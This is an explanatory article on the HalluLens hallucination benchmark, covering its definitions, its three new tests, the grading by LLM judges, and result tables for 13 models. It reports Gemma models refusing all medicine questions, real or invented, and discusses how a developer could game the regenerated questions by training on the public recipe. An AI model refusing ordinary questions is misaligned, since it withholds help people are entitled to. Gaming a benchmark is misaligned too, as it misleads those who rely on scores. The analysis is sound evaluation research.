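# HalluLens: a benchmark for extrinsic and intrinsic hallucination in language models

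## What HalluLens counts as a hallucination

HalluLens is a benchmark, a standard set of tests, for measuring how often large language models hallucinate, or loosely, make things up. Eight researchers at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, with Yejin Bang and Ziwei Ji as first authors, posted it in April 2025, and the Association for Computational Linguistics published it that July at its annual meeting in Vienna. Much of the work concerns terminology. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) complain that people who build hallucination benchmarks often do not specify which type of hallucination they mean, and that researchers routinely confuse hallucination with plain factual error. They respond with a pair of definitions and six tests. In two of the three new tests, the model must supply facts from Wikipedia, and in the third it is asked about things with invented names.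 The other three are existing tests that check whether the model sticks to a text it is given.

A language model learns from its training data, a very large body of text that developers collect, much of it from the public web. Collection stops at a date called the knowledge cutoff, and the model has no record of later events unless someone puts them in the prompt. When a question goes beyond what the model has learned, it can invent an answer or give a refusal, a reply that it does not know or cannot find the information. Data leakage occurs when test questions or answers end up in the training data, after which a good score may show only that the model has memorised the test. Benchmarks that stay on the web for years tend to have this problem, so the HalluLens code has a language model write new extrinsic test questions for each evaluation. Because one run of one test produces 5,000 answers,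 far more than most teams would want to read, the code also uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers.

### The three definitions

In HalluLens, an extrinsic hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the model's training data and that the input can neither support nor refute. An intrinsic hallucination is output that contradicts the input or that the input does not support. HalluLens treats factuality separately, as the correctness of output judged against an outside source of established knowledge.

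Bang and colleagues illustrate these distinctions mostly with the Olympics. A user asks a model with a knowledge cutoff of September 2023 when the latest Summer Games were, and the model names Tokyo, in July and August 2021. The example is dated December 2024, so the answer is wrong, because Paris had hosted the Games that summer. But the answer agrees with everything the model could have learned before its cutoff, so it is a factual error and not a hallucination of either kind. If the model had named Cape Town, which has never hosted the Summer Games, the answer would have been an extrinsic hallucination.

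A true answer can still be an intrinsic hallucination. For example, a user might provide a document that says the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars and ask where, according to the document, they were held. If the model answers Paris, it is hallucinating, because the user asked what the document says.

In the remaining example, a user asks about a bookstore in Hong Kong named Storyhouse. No such shop exists, so the training data cannot contain anything about it. A model that describes the shop's unique collection of novels commits an extrinsic hallucination; it should refuse to answer instead.

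HalluLens separates hallucinations from factual errors partly because the remedies differ. Training a model to refuse when it is unsure prevents some hallucinations but doesn't add to its knowledge of Paris. Giving it up-to-date documents to consult can correct the Tokyo answer. A single score that mixed the two failures wouldn't show a developer which remedy to use. The paper also argues from principle that judging factuality requires an authority outside the model, and people may disagree about which authority to trust. Hallucination is instead judged against the training data and the prompt, which are fixed for any given model.

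### How the older terms changed meaning

The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" predate HalluLens. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) used both for systems that transform one text into another, such as summarisers and translators. Ji, Bang and Pascale Fung worked on both papers. The survey classified hallucinations by comparing the output with the source text. Suppose an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. If a summary gives the year as 2021, the error is intrinsic because it contradicts the source. If a summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article neither confirms nor denies, the addition is extrinsic. Ji and colleagues noted that such an addition may well be true, and even useful.

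HalluLens keeps the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but defines extrinsic hallucination relative to the training data instead of the source text. This reverses the classification in at least one case. Ji and colleagues counted a model's recitation of private phone numbers from its training corpus as hallucination because the numbers appear nowhere in the source text. Under the HalluLens definition, a faithful recitation cannot be an extrinsic hallucination because it matches the training data.

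Two widely cited surveys had meanwhile broadened the term in another way. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang et al., 2023) proposed two main categories, "factuality hallucination" and "faithfulness hallucination". *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Yue Zhang et al., 2023) proposed three, one of which covers conflict with established world knowledge. Bang and colleagues object that both schemes class a factual error as a hallucination regardless of what the model learned in training.

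| Scheme | Kinds of hallucination | What one checks against | The Tokyo answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Intrinsic, extrinsic | The source text, for both | No verdict without a source text |
| Huang et al. | Factuality, faithfulness | Real-world facts; the user's instructions and context, and the output's own logic | Factuality hallucination |
| Zhang and colleagues | Input-conflicting, context-conflicting, fact-conflicting | The user's input; the model's own earlier output; world knowledge | Fact-conflicting hallucination |
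| Bang and colleagues | Extrinsic, intrinsic | The training data; the input | Not a hallucination |

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey from six months after HalluLens, still follows the older usage and defines both intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination against a reference answer. Its example is a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. The reply "Charles Dickens" counts as intrinsic because it contradicts the reference, while a correct reply that adds a detail about when the author finished the manuscript counts as extrinsic. Under the HalluLens definitions, the Dickens reply is extrinsic because the user supplied no text, and the added detail is not a hallucination if the training data support it. Rates of "extrinsic hallucination" from two papers can therefore measure different things.

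### Two awkward cases

The sentence about Chinese vaccine trials is also hard to classify under HalluLens's definitions. It counts as intrinsic because the article does not support it. The article does not refute it either, so it meets half of the extrinsic definition. The other half is inconsistency with the training data, so the sentence is only intrinsic if those data contain reports of Chinese trials, and both kinds if they don't. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the HalluLens wording about training data but illustrates it with this same summary, which is really an example of the older definition. The overlap causes few problems within the benchmark, since the extrinsic tests supply no document and the intrinsic tests always do.

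Bang and colleagues do not count output as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, even if the output is false. They also exempt controversial claims that have some supporting evidence in the data. This rule is very generous to a model trained on much of the public web, where most popular myths appear somewhere. A model does hallucinate, however, if its training data contains two conflicting accounts and it produces a third that matches neither. The rule will seem perverse to a reader who wants to know whether to believe an answer. It makes more sense to a developer, because a model that repeats a myth has learned its training data correctly and the error is in the data.

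HalluLens's definitions do not settle whether a sound inference counts as a hallucination when it is consistent with the training data but not stated there. The extrinsic tests avoid this problem by requiring the model to recall facts or refuse to answer.

### TruthfulQA, SimpleQA and FreshQA

Bang and colleagues class TruthfulQA, a 2022 test of whether models repeat common human misconceptions, as a factuality test. The errors it catches come largely from falsehoods in the training data, which Bang and colleagues' definition of hallucination excludes. It also contains many questions whose answers change over time. *Through the Lens of Core Competency* (2023), a survey of evaluation methods, called TruthfulQA the most popular dataset for quantifying hallucination.

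HalluLens also argues that TruthfulQA is flawed even as a factuality test. The researchers ran Meta's own Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct under the usual multiple-choice scoring, MC1, which offers several fixed answers to each question and takes the one with the highest total log probability as the model's choice. They then let the model answer in full and examined the cases where it had diverged from the official answer. MC1 had marked more than 200 items, about a quarter of the test, as wrong although the model could have been factually correct.

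Some of the examples are persuasive. The official answer to what "WIKI" stands for is that it does not stand for anything. Llama explained that the word comes from the Hawaiian "wikiwiki" and was marked wrong. Asked who said "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar", it replied that people often attribute the line to Freud without solid evidence, while the official answer is that nobody knows. The official answer on cannabis is that recreational use is illegal in every Asian country, but the question never mentions recreational use, and Thailand decriminalised the drug for a time after the test came out. Some official answers amount to refusals, such as "I have no comment". The authors suspect that log-probability scoring also favours options that sound like the model's own style, whether or not they are true.

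A model can give a defensible free answer even if the option it favoured under MC1 was false, so the figure of 200 is better read as a count of doubtful marks than of wrong ones. The error analysis also has no bearing on the reclassification of TruthfulQA. Under the HalluLens definitions, TruthfulQA would test factuality even if it had no errors, and a reader who rejects those definitions can accept the error analysis and still call TruthfulQA a hallucination test.

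Bang and colleagues use two criteria to decide which other tests could measure extrinsic hallucination: whether the answers lie within the training data, and whether the scoring accounts for refusals. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, comes close to meeting both. About 80% of its questions draw on Wikipedia, and its graders already sort replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Its existing scores therefore only need to be reinterpreted. The share of attempted answers that are incorrect becomes the hallucination rate, and "not attempted" replies can indicate false refusals. PopQA, which asks about obscure entities, has suitable questions but would need a measure of refusal. FreshQA cannot be converted because its makers keep its answers current, so a model with an older cutoff loses points for outdated answers like the one in the Tokyo example, which should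 not count as hallucinations.

HalluLens reports that SimpleQA and its own short-answer Wikipedia test rank models similarly. This supports the conversion, but it also suggests that the two concepts may be hard to tell apart by score when the facts do not change.

### Can anyone check the training data?

Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders cannot check whether it contains a given claim. Bang and colleagues acknowledge that training data are vast and "often opaque", but argue that Wikipedia is a safe stand-in because the developers of the major models all include it. They use pages collected on 4 September 2023, and suggest that developers evaluating their own models substitute whichever version matches their training set. The invented names need no stand-in, since something that does not exist should be missing from every model's training data.

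It is reasonable to assume that models have read Wikipedia, but Wikipedia is much smaller than the training data it represents. When annotators checked 500 claims from the long-answer test by hand, they could not verify 5% of them in Wikipedia. The benchmark counts these as hallucinations, though some may well have support elsewhere in the training data. Under the benchmark's definition, a model that repeats a falsehood it read on a web forum has not hallucinated, but if Wikipedia contradicts the falsehood, the judge marks the answer wrong, just as it would in a factuality test. The Wikipedia tests still differ from an ordinary quiz, mainly because they use a reference from a fixed date, so models aren't penalized for later events, and because they count refusals separately.

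In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) keep the HalluLens distinction but soften the definition to refer to knowledge the model "is expected to have encountered during pretraining", with Wikipedia as a proxy. This wording is closer to what the tests can establish.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, let the reference vary, but they want everyone who reports a hallucination to specify the "reference world" that determines what is true, which parts of it the model could see, and which source takes priority when sources conflict. This mostly resolves the argument over Tokyo, because the answer is a hallucination relative to the world of December 2024 and correct relative to Wikipedia in September 2023. For open-ended questions they recommend a bounded, dated reference such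 as a Wikipedia snapshot, which is what HalluLens uses in practice, regardless of its stated definition. They still differ from HalluLens on claims that nobody can check. They count only false claims as hallucinations, not unknown ones such as a population figure for Freedonia, the fictional country in a Marx Brothers film. In HalluLens an unverifiable answer counts against the model, and so does any information about a thing that does not exist.

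Researchers can also search the training data itself. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models to prompts in nine domains. For some of the errors, they searched large public text collections that developers widely use for training. For a closed model such as GPT-4, these collections are also a stand-in for the training data, though a much broader one than Wikipedia. They sorted the errors by origin. In a Type A error, the correct fact was in the training data but the model got it wrong. In a Type B error, the data contained an incorrect fact, or the model took a fact out of context. In a Type C error, the data contained neither the correct fact nor an incorrect one, and the model over-generalised.

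Ravichander and colleagues count all three types as hallucinations because they define the term by conflict with established world knowledge or with the supplied text. HalluLens would not count a Type B error that repeats a false statement from the training data. It would also exclude some Type A errors, because a large corpus can easily contain both the right fact and a wrong one, and a claim supported by any part of the corpus is not a hallucination under its rule.

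The cases they traced show that this can change whether an error counts as a hallucination. When models gave US senators the wrong educational affiliations, the correct information was often in the data, so the HalluLens definition would usually count the errors as hallucinations. When models wrote code that imports packages missing from the official Python index, the names often appeared in the training data exactly as the models wrote them. Read strictly, the definition would not count many of those names as hallucinations. But a programmer who tries to install one will still find that the official index has no such package or, worse, that an attacker has since registered the name.

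## Testing recall with newly generated Wikipedia questions

Two of the HalluLens tests, PreciseWikiQA and LongWiki, measure how well a model recalls facts from Wikipedia, which stands in for the training data. PreciseWikiQA questions call for a word or phrase, and LongWiki questions call for at least a paragraph. Both tests use new questions for each evaluation to guard against data leakage, a method Bang and colleagues call dynamic test generation. Two models tested a month apart therefore face different questions, and their scores are comparable only if the two sets are about equally hard.

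### How the code writes short questions

The questions come from GoodWiki, a public collection of 44,754 good-quality Wikipedia pages from September 2023. The code sorts these pages into ten bins by prominence to keep the difficulty steady. Facts on a prominent page probably appeared many times in a model's training data, and those on an obscure page only once or twice. Bang and colleagues contrast prominent topics such as World War II and the band Maroon 5 with *Nesomys narindaensis*, an extinct rodent from north-western Madagascar.

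They measure prominence by harmonic centrality, a score based on the links between pages. Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *Axioms for Centrality*, define it for a page x as

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x), summed over every page y other than x,

where d(y, x) is the smallest number of links a reader must follow to get from y to x. HalluLens takes its scores from WikiRank, a public ranking of Wikipedia pages, whose explanatory page, *How does it work?*, includes an example. If 50 pages link directly to a page, they add 50 points. Another 80 pages at two links' distance add half a point each, and 100 pages at three links' distance add a third of a point each, for a total of 123.3. Pages from which no chain of links leads to x add nothing. Closeness, an older measure that takes the reciprocal of the summed distances, breaks down when some pages are unreachable. Of the measures that Boldi and Vigna compared,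 only harmonic centrality satisfied all their axioms.

WikiRank's makers warn that no centrality measure fully captures importance. HalluLens uses WikiRank's centrality scores to estimate something even less directly related, how often a page's content appears in training data. The results partly support this use, since every model answered more questions correctly in the easier bins.

The code draws 500 pages at random from each bin, 5,000 in all, and picks one section at random from each page. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a Meta model, writes a question from the section. The prompt requires an objective question that the section fully answers, with a single answer of a word or a phrase. In a separate step, the same model receives the question with the reference text and either answers it or replies "unanswerable", in which case the code requests another question. The code also drops any question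 whose answer is longer than ten words.

The paper's example questions include who played flute on "Living in the Material World" and who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. The second shows that an ambiguous question can get past these filters. President Truman relieved MacArthur by removing him from command, but in military usage General Matthew Ridgway also relieved him by taking over from him. A model that names one of the two could be marked wrong because the expected answer is the other.

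### Three rates, and a fourth

The model under test sees only the question. Llama-3.1-70B then grades the reply in two stages. It first decides whether the reply is a refusal, which includes saying that more context is needed. A reply that disputes the question counts as an attempt. In one example from the grading instructions, a chatbot denies that the cyclist Anna van der Breggen joined a team in 2014 that marked a turning point in her career, and adds that it could find no information about one. This is labelled an attempt, so a similar reply would probably be counted as a hallucination, although the chatbot has invented very little.

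In the second stage the judge compares each attempted answer with the reference answer and labels it correct, incorrect or unverifiable. Incorrect and unverifiable answers both count as hallucinations, because every question is supposed to have an answer in Wikipedia. Bang and colleagues report three rates:

- The **false refusal rate** is the share of all questions that the model refuses.
- The **hallucination rate when not refused** is the share of attempted answers that are incorrect or unverifiable.
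- The **correct answer rate** is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, with refusals counted as not correct.

Any two of these determine the third, because a model has to attempt a question to get it right:

correct answer rate = (1 − false refusal rate) × (1 − hallucination rate when not refused)

Llama-3.1-405B refused 56.77% of the questions and hallucinated in 26.84% of the 43.23% it attempted. It therefore answered 31.6% of all questions correctly (0.4323 × 0.7316), in line with the reported 31.62%. GPT-4o refused only 4.13% and hallucinated in 45.15% of its attempts, so it answered 52.6% of all questions correctly (0.9587 × 0.5485), in line with the reported 52.59%.

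The same figures imply that Llama-3.1-405B answers about 12% of all questions incorrectly and GPT-4o about 43%, rates that the paper does not report. In a run of 5,000 questions, Llama would give roughly 1,580 right answers and 580 wrong ones, and GPT-4o would give roughly 2,630 right and 2,160 wrong.

The table shows results for all 13 models, which date from 2024, as percentages averaged over three runs. The last column gives the percentage of questions that the model neither refused nor answered correctly.

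| Model | Refused | Hallucinated when not refused | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.8 | 26.8 | 31.6 | 11.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.0 | 37.3 | 30.1 | 17.9 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 45.2 | 52.6 | 43.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1 | 48.4 | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.0 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 40.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63.6 | 51.3 | 17.7 | 18.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7 | 56.2 | 19.0 | 24.4 |
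| Gemma-2-27B | 19.2 | 68.3 | 25.6 | 55.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.1 | 75.5 | 24.2 | 74.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22.9 | 76.0 | 18.5 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.9 | 78.1 | 18.4 | 65.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8 | 81.2 | 17.3 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9 | 85.2 | 12.7 | 73.4 |

Llama-3.1-8B gave the fewest wrong answers of any model because it refused five questions in six, but nearly half of its attempts were wrong. Hallucination rates are also harder to compare because each model's rate covers a different set of questions. The Llama and Claude models refused more often on obscure topics, so the questions they attempted tended to be easier, while GPT-4o attempted nearly everything. This difference may explain part of the gap between Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o, but probably not all of it, since Llama-3.1-405B's rate stayed fairly level from the hardest bin to the easiest.

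### Grading a paragraph claim by claim

LongWiki has 250 prompts, 50 from each of the five easier bins. Bang and colleagues left out the harder bins because models would refuse so many of those questions that too little text would be left to grade. Llama-3.1-70B uses a Wikipedia section to write each prompt, such as a request to describe the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on Réunion. It then checks that the section answers the prompt and writes a mock answer. The code discards the prompt if the mock answer is shorter than four sentences. Bang and colleagues examined 100 of these prompts and judged that all could be answered from the reference text and that 97 needed a paragraph-long answer.

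A long answer can be partly right, so the code grades its claims separately. Llama-3.1-70B first sets aside the refusals, and Llama-3.1-405B then splits each remaining answer into claims. For instance, it would split a sentence about the flag of the Empress of Japan into one claim about its chrysanthemum design, one about its white background and one about its square shape.

The code then looks for evidence in the page that the question came from and in pages whose titles contain names mentioned in the prompt. It cuts these pages into passages of 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and picks the five passages most similar to the claim. Llama-3.1-405B decides whether those passages support the claim. A claim without support counts as a hallucination.

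Suppose an answer contains N claims, of which S have support. Its scores are:

- Precision = S / N
- Recall@32 = S / 32, with a maximum of 1
- F1@32 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer with 20 supported claims out of 30 has a precision of 66.7%, a recall of 62.5% and an F1 of 64.5%. F1 includes recall so that a model can't score well by writing very little. An answer with only five claims, all supported, would have perfect precision but an F1 of 27%.

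A drawback of the formula is that it rewards length. An answer with 64 claims, half of them unsupported, has an F1 of 66.7%. That is higher than the score for the answer with 20 supported claims out of 30, although the longer answer contains 32 unsupported claims instead of 10. Similarly, Qwen2.5-14B scored a higher F1 than Claude 3 Haiku (60.1 against 58.5), even though only 52.8% of its claims were supported, compared with 65.2% for Haiku. Precision is therefore the better first measure of how much a model makes up.

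GPT-4o had the highest F1, at 75.80, with a precision of 71.03 and a recall of 84.89. Mistral-7B had the lowest F1, at 46.08. Mistral-Nemo had the lowest precision, with only 38% of its claims supported. The models refused much less often than in PreciseWikiQA, as one would expect given the easier topics. Llama-3.1-8B refused 22.67% of the prompts, and GPT-4o refused 0.13%, or one prompt in 750 over the three runs.

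Most of this method comes from earlier tools for checking factuality. The main change is that LongWiki looks for evidence only in Wikipedia, while SAFE, one of those tools, searches the web. HalluLens makes this change because it separates hallucination from factuality. *FactAlign* (2024), a paper on training models to be more factual in long answers, made the same substitution to save money and found that it had very little effect on the results for the topics tested. Its counts of supported and unsupported claims had correlations of 0.93 and 0.82 with SAFE's.

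### How far to trust the grading

Annotators checked 250 of the PreciseWikiQA reference answers against the source text and found 243 (97.2%) correct and two partly correct. The paper says they could not verify 0.02%, which would be less than one answer. This is probably a typo for 2%, which would account for the remaining five. At this error rate, about 140 reference answers in a run of 5,000 questions would be faulty. An error rate of 2.8% is small compared with hallucination rates of 27% to 85%, but it would matter more for a model that almost never hallucinated.

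Llama-3.1-70B was right in 96.67% of the refusal judgements and 95.56% of the correctness judgements that people checked. Bang and colleagues report no sample size for these figures.

The correctness prompt printed in the paper contradicts itself. It lists "CORRECT", "INCORRECT" and "UNVERIFIABLE" as the judge's options, but ends with "Please answer with Yes or No without any explanation." Both the preprint and the published version contain this mistake. A judge that follows the last line cannot mark an answer as unverifiable. This may not affect the hallucination rate much, since "No" covers both incorrect and unverifiable answers, which count the same. The accuracy figure also suggests that Llama-3.1-70B handles the contradiction adequately, assuming that the experiments used the prompt as printed. Another judge may handle it differently.

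LongWiki's grading is much less reliable. Annotators checked 500 claims by hand, and the automatic verdict matched theirs on 76.8%, which Bang and colleagues describe as comparable to earlier studies. In 15.4% of cases, the code failed to retrieve relevant evidence from Wikipedia. In 6.8%, the verdict was still right, possibly because the fact was in the judge model's training data. One such claim was that human hair is made of keratin.

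The automatic verdict was wrong for 116 of the 500 claims. Retrieval failed for 77 claims, but the judge still got 34 of those right, leaving 43 errors that better retrieval might have prevented. The other 73 errors must have a different cause, such as the judge misreading the passages. Missing evidence mostly makes true claims look invented, so LongWiki probably understates precision somewhat. These errors can't easily explain the 30-point gap between GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, but differences of two or three points between models with similar scores mean little.

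Two of the models under test also help run the benchmark. Llama-3.1-70B writes the questions, supplies the reference answers and grades the replies, and Llama-3.1-405B checks the LongWiki claims. Four of the five lowest hallucination rates in the table belong to Llama models. This could reflect bias, for example if Llama models find questions phrased by a Llama model easier, but it could also be because the Llama 3.1 models readily refuse when unsure.

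Some evidence counts against a large bias. Grading against a short reference answer leaves little room for favouritism, and in LongWiki, where there is more room, GPT-4o still beat the best Llama model by 14 points. But in the test with invented names, Bang and colleagues found that scores varied with the model that had invented the names, so they combined three models from different companies. They did not do this for the Wikipedia tests. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) later replaced Llama with Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, but still used one model to write the questions and grade the answers.

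### Is the test "ungameable"?

Bang and colleagues write in the preprint that generating new questions makes PreciseWikiQA "ungameable". In the published version, they describe the test more modestly as robust to unintentional data leakage, though they still call for an "ungameable" evaluation in the introduction. In the notes supplied with the code, they write that regeneration keeps the evaluation "not gameable".

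Scores change little from one set of new questions to the next. Over three runs, the standard deviation, averaged across models, was 0.64 percentage points for the false refusal rate, 1.01 for the hallucination rate and 0.56 for the correct answer rate. This is about as steady as a test of this size can be, because randomly sampling 5,000 questions would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 0.6 points for a model with a true correct answer rate of 25%. LongWiki scores vary a little more, with standard deviations of 0.95 for precision, 1.85 for recall and 1.20 for F1.

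Regenerating the questions prevents the usual kind of leak, because questions generated after the developer collected the training data cannot be in it. Bang and colleagues want the training data to include the facts themselves, so only the test's wording and answer key need to be kept out.

But regenerating the questions offers little protection against a developer who trains on questions made by the same recipe. The code, prompts, page collection and centrality scores are all public, and anyone can download the model that writes the questions. Each run uses about one page in nine, so nine runs' worth of questions would be enough to cover every page in GoodWiki once. A developer could even generate questions for every section of every page. Later official runs would draw on the same sections, prompt and question-writing model, so many of their questions would closely resemble ones the developer's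 model had already been trained on.

Part of the resulting gain would be real, because the model would know more facts from those 44,754 pages. But its score would no longer be a good guide to how often it invents things about other topics, which is what most people want from a hallucination benchmark. A developer could also cause this unintentionally by training on machine-written questions about Wikipedia. The published wording covers a leaked list of questions but not this kind of training.

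Regenerating the questions also makes mistakes harder to correct. Once someone finds a bad question in a fixed test, they can remove it permanently. Each run of PreciseWikiQA has a new set of about 140 faulty reference answers, and identifying them would require checking all 5,000 answers.

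## Testing invented names and faithfulness to a supplied text

NonExistentRefusal, the third new test in HalluLens, consists of questions about things that do not exist. The right response is to refuse, whereas in the Wikipedia tests a refusal counts against the model. The score is the false acceptance rate, the share of questions for which the model treats the thing as real.

### Where the names come from

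In MixedEntities, one of the test's two parts, the code invents names by swapping words between real ones. One example is *Penapis lusitanica*, supposedly an animal. The names of animals, plants and bacteria come from ITIS, a public database with more than 145,000 taxonomic records, and the names of medicines come from a list of about 250,000 products. The code checks that each new name is missing from the database and produces 8,000 names, 2,000 in each of the four domains. ITIS lists only a fraction of described species, so a few of the invented names may belong to real organisms, though a random pairing will rarely match one.

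GeneratedEntities covers businesses, events and product brands. A typical prompt tells a language model that the user is opening a restaurant in some city and wants a name that is new there but sounds familiar. The code then uses Brave's web search to confirm that each name does not exist.

HalluLens uses Llama-3.1-405B, GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo in rotating roles to create the invented names. Two of the models generate names, and the third combines them into a set of 650: 300 businesses, 300 events and 50 brands. Three such sets give a total of 1,950 names.

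Bang and colleagues rotate the models that invent the names because scores depended on which model had invented them. Mistral-Nemo's false acceptance rate was lowest, at 74.62%, on names it had invented itself, and they conclude that models often recognise their own inventions. That explanation does not fit Llama-3.1-405B, whose names were harder for both GPT-4o and Llama itself, perhaps because Llama writes more convincing names. As a check, they replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3 Sonnet as a name-writer, and the ranking of the three models they compared did not change. This is weak evidence that three name-writers are enough, because three models can be ranked in only six ways.

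The code puts each name into one of ten question templates, and Llama-3.1-70B judges whether the reply treats the thing as real. A model can pass and still give useful information, as in one of the judge's worked examples, where a chatbot finds nothing on *Pseudopagurodes crinita* but describes the genus *Pseudopagurodes*. A hedged reply that treats an invented name as real fails, just as a long made-up description would. Bang and colleagues quote a Claude model that called the invented *Koponeniella brandegeei* a flowering plant native to Mexico, then added that it could not confidently say more. People checked 440 replies and agreed with the judge on 94.77% of them.

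### Which names models accept

The table shows false acceptance rates as percentages, alongside each model's refusals on PreciseWikiQA. The average weights the two parts equally, although MixedEntities has four times as many names as the other.

| Model | MixedEntities | GeneratedEntities | Average | Refused on PreciseWikiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 11.5 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 56.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 6.6 | 13.2 | 83.1 |
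| Llama-3.1-70B | 40.7 | 7.3 | 24.0 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.1 | 11.2 | 29.6 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5 | 13.4 | 36.9 | 56.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 69.1 | 10.4 | 39.8 | 63.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.7 | 21.5 | 40.1 | 22.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.9 | 14.8 | 40.8 | 20.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 61.0 | 20.9 | 41.0 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 18.7 | 42.3 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5 | 34.2 | 49.4 | 13.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 90.9 | 76.1 | 83.5 | 1.1 |
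| Mistral-7B | 94.7 | 78.0 | 86.4 | 7.8 |

All 13 models had higher false acceptance rates on MixedEntities than on GeneratedEntities. The text of the preprint gives the opposite result, with "generally higher" false acceptance on GeneratedEntities, and the published appendix repeats the sentence. But the sentence ends with the conclusion that models are more cautious about the businesses, events and products in GeneratedEntities, which agrees with the figures, so "higher" is probably a slip for "lower".

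The gap between the two parts is large, and the paper doesn't explain it. A likely reason is that a recombined species name often contains a real genus, which a model can use to write a plausible sentence, while an invented restaurant name gives it less information to use. The rates also vary a lot within MixedEntities. GPT-4o accepted 22% of the invented medicines, 68% of the animals, 82% of the plants and 91% of the bacteria. Llama-3.1-405B accepted between 9% and 14% in all four domains.

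Despite the different levels, the two parts rank the models similarly. Their rank correlation (Kendall's τ) is 0.59, which means that 62 of the 78 possible pairs of the 13 models are in the same order in both parts.

Models also accepted invented businesses and events more often when the place was moderately well known than when it was famous or obscure. Bang and colleagues suggest that a model has enough information about a famous city to detect a fake, and can detect that it has little information about an obscure one, but cannot reliably judge how much it has about places in between. They did not test this explanation.

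### Gemma and the medicines

Google's two Gemma models refused to discuss any medicine, real or invented. Bang and colleagues confirmed this on a subset of the replies, then assigned both models a false acceptance rate of 0% for medicines without running the judge.

Gemma-2-27B accepted 77.98% of the invented animals, 76.05% of the plants and 89.83% of the bacteria, an average of 81.3%. Including the zero it was assigned for medicines lowers the average to 60.97%, the figure in the paper. This makes Gemma look about five points better than GPT-4o, which scored 65.89%. Without the medicine questions, GPT-4o's rate rises to 80.6% and Gemma's lead disappears. Those questions lower both models' averages, but only GPT-4o had to recognise that it did not know the names.

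A model that refused every question would get a perfect 0% on NonExistentRefusal. The test contains no real names, so a model that detects fakes and one that avoids the subject can get the same score. A model that refused everything would have a false refusal rate of 100% on PreciseWikiQA, but those questions range over all of Wikipedia, so refusing only the ones about medicines would barely raise the rate. Mixing real species and medicines in with the invented ones would be a better control, and it would take little work because the databases already contain the real names.

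### Refusing and inventing

Llama-3.1-405B accepted the fewest invented names but refused more than half of the Wikipedia questions, while GPT-4o refused very few questions but accepted many more of the names. The clearest sign of a trade-off is the difference between Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, a later release of the same size. Refusals fell from 52% to 20% and correct answers rose from 30% to 40%, but false acceptance of invented names rose from 24% to 41%. Bang and colleagues suspect that such differences come from post-training, the stage at which developers shape how a model responds to users.

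A model that answers more readily will make fewer false refusals and more false acceptances, but a model that is better at telling what it knows from what it doesn't can reduce both. For example, Llama-3.1-405B refused less often than Claude 3 Haiku and accepted far fewer invented names. Haiku attempted only 36% of the Wikipedia questions yet accepted 40% of the invented names, which suggests that its refusals had little to do with whether an answer existed, although the two tests cover different subjects. Qwen2.5-14B beat Llama-3.3-70B on both measures, but 78% of the Wikipedia answers it attempted were wrong, so a model can be fairly good at spotting invented names and still bad at recalling facts.

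Any overall ranking therefore depends on how much harm an invention does. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions like those in PreciseWikiQA and 1,000 about things that do not exist. At the reported rates, the three models would do as follows:

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Invented things accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 316 | 116 | 69 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 398 | 402 | 408 |
| GPT-4o | 526 | 433 | 423 |

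GPT-4o gives 210 more right answers than Llama-3.1-405B, but also 671 more invented ones. If a right answer earns one point, GPT-4o comes out ahead only when the penalty for an invented answer is less than about a third of a point. Llama-3.3-70B does not come first at any penalty. If users never asked about nonexistent things, the break-even penalty would rise to about two-thirds of a point, so the comparison also depends on the mix of questions. HalluLens reports the tests separately and leaves this weighing to the reader.

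### Three tests that supply a text

For intrinsic hallucination, HalluLens adopts three existing tests.

The first test, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, measures how often models introduce hallucinations when they summarise a document. Vectara sells document software, including the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), the classifier that grades the summaries. HHEM compares each summary with its source and scores it from 0 to 1, with scores below 0.5 counted as hallucinated. In December 2024, when the documents were news articles, Bang and colleagues found rates of 1.5% for GPT-4o, 3.9% for Llama-3.1-405B and 4.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only very small models still did badly, such as the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 1.1, at 27.8%. The preprint already called the test somewhat saturated for advanced models.

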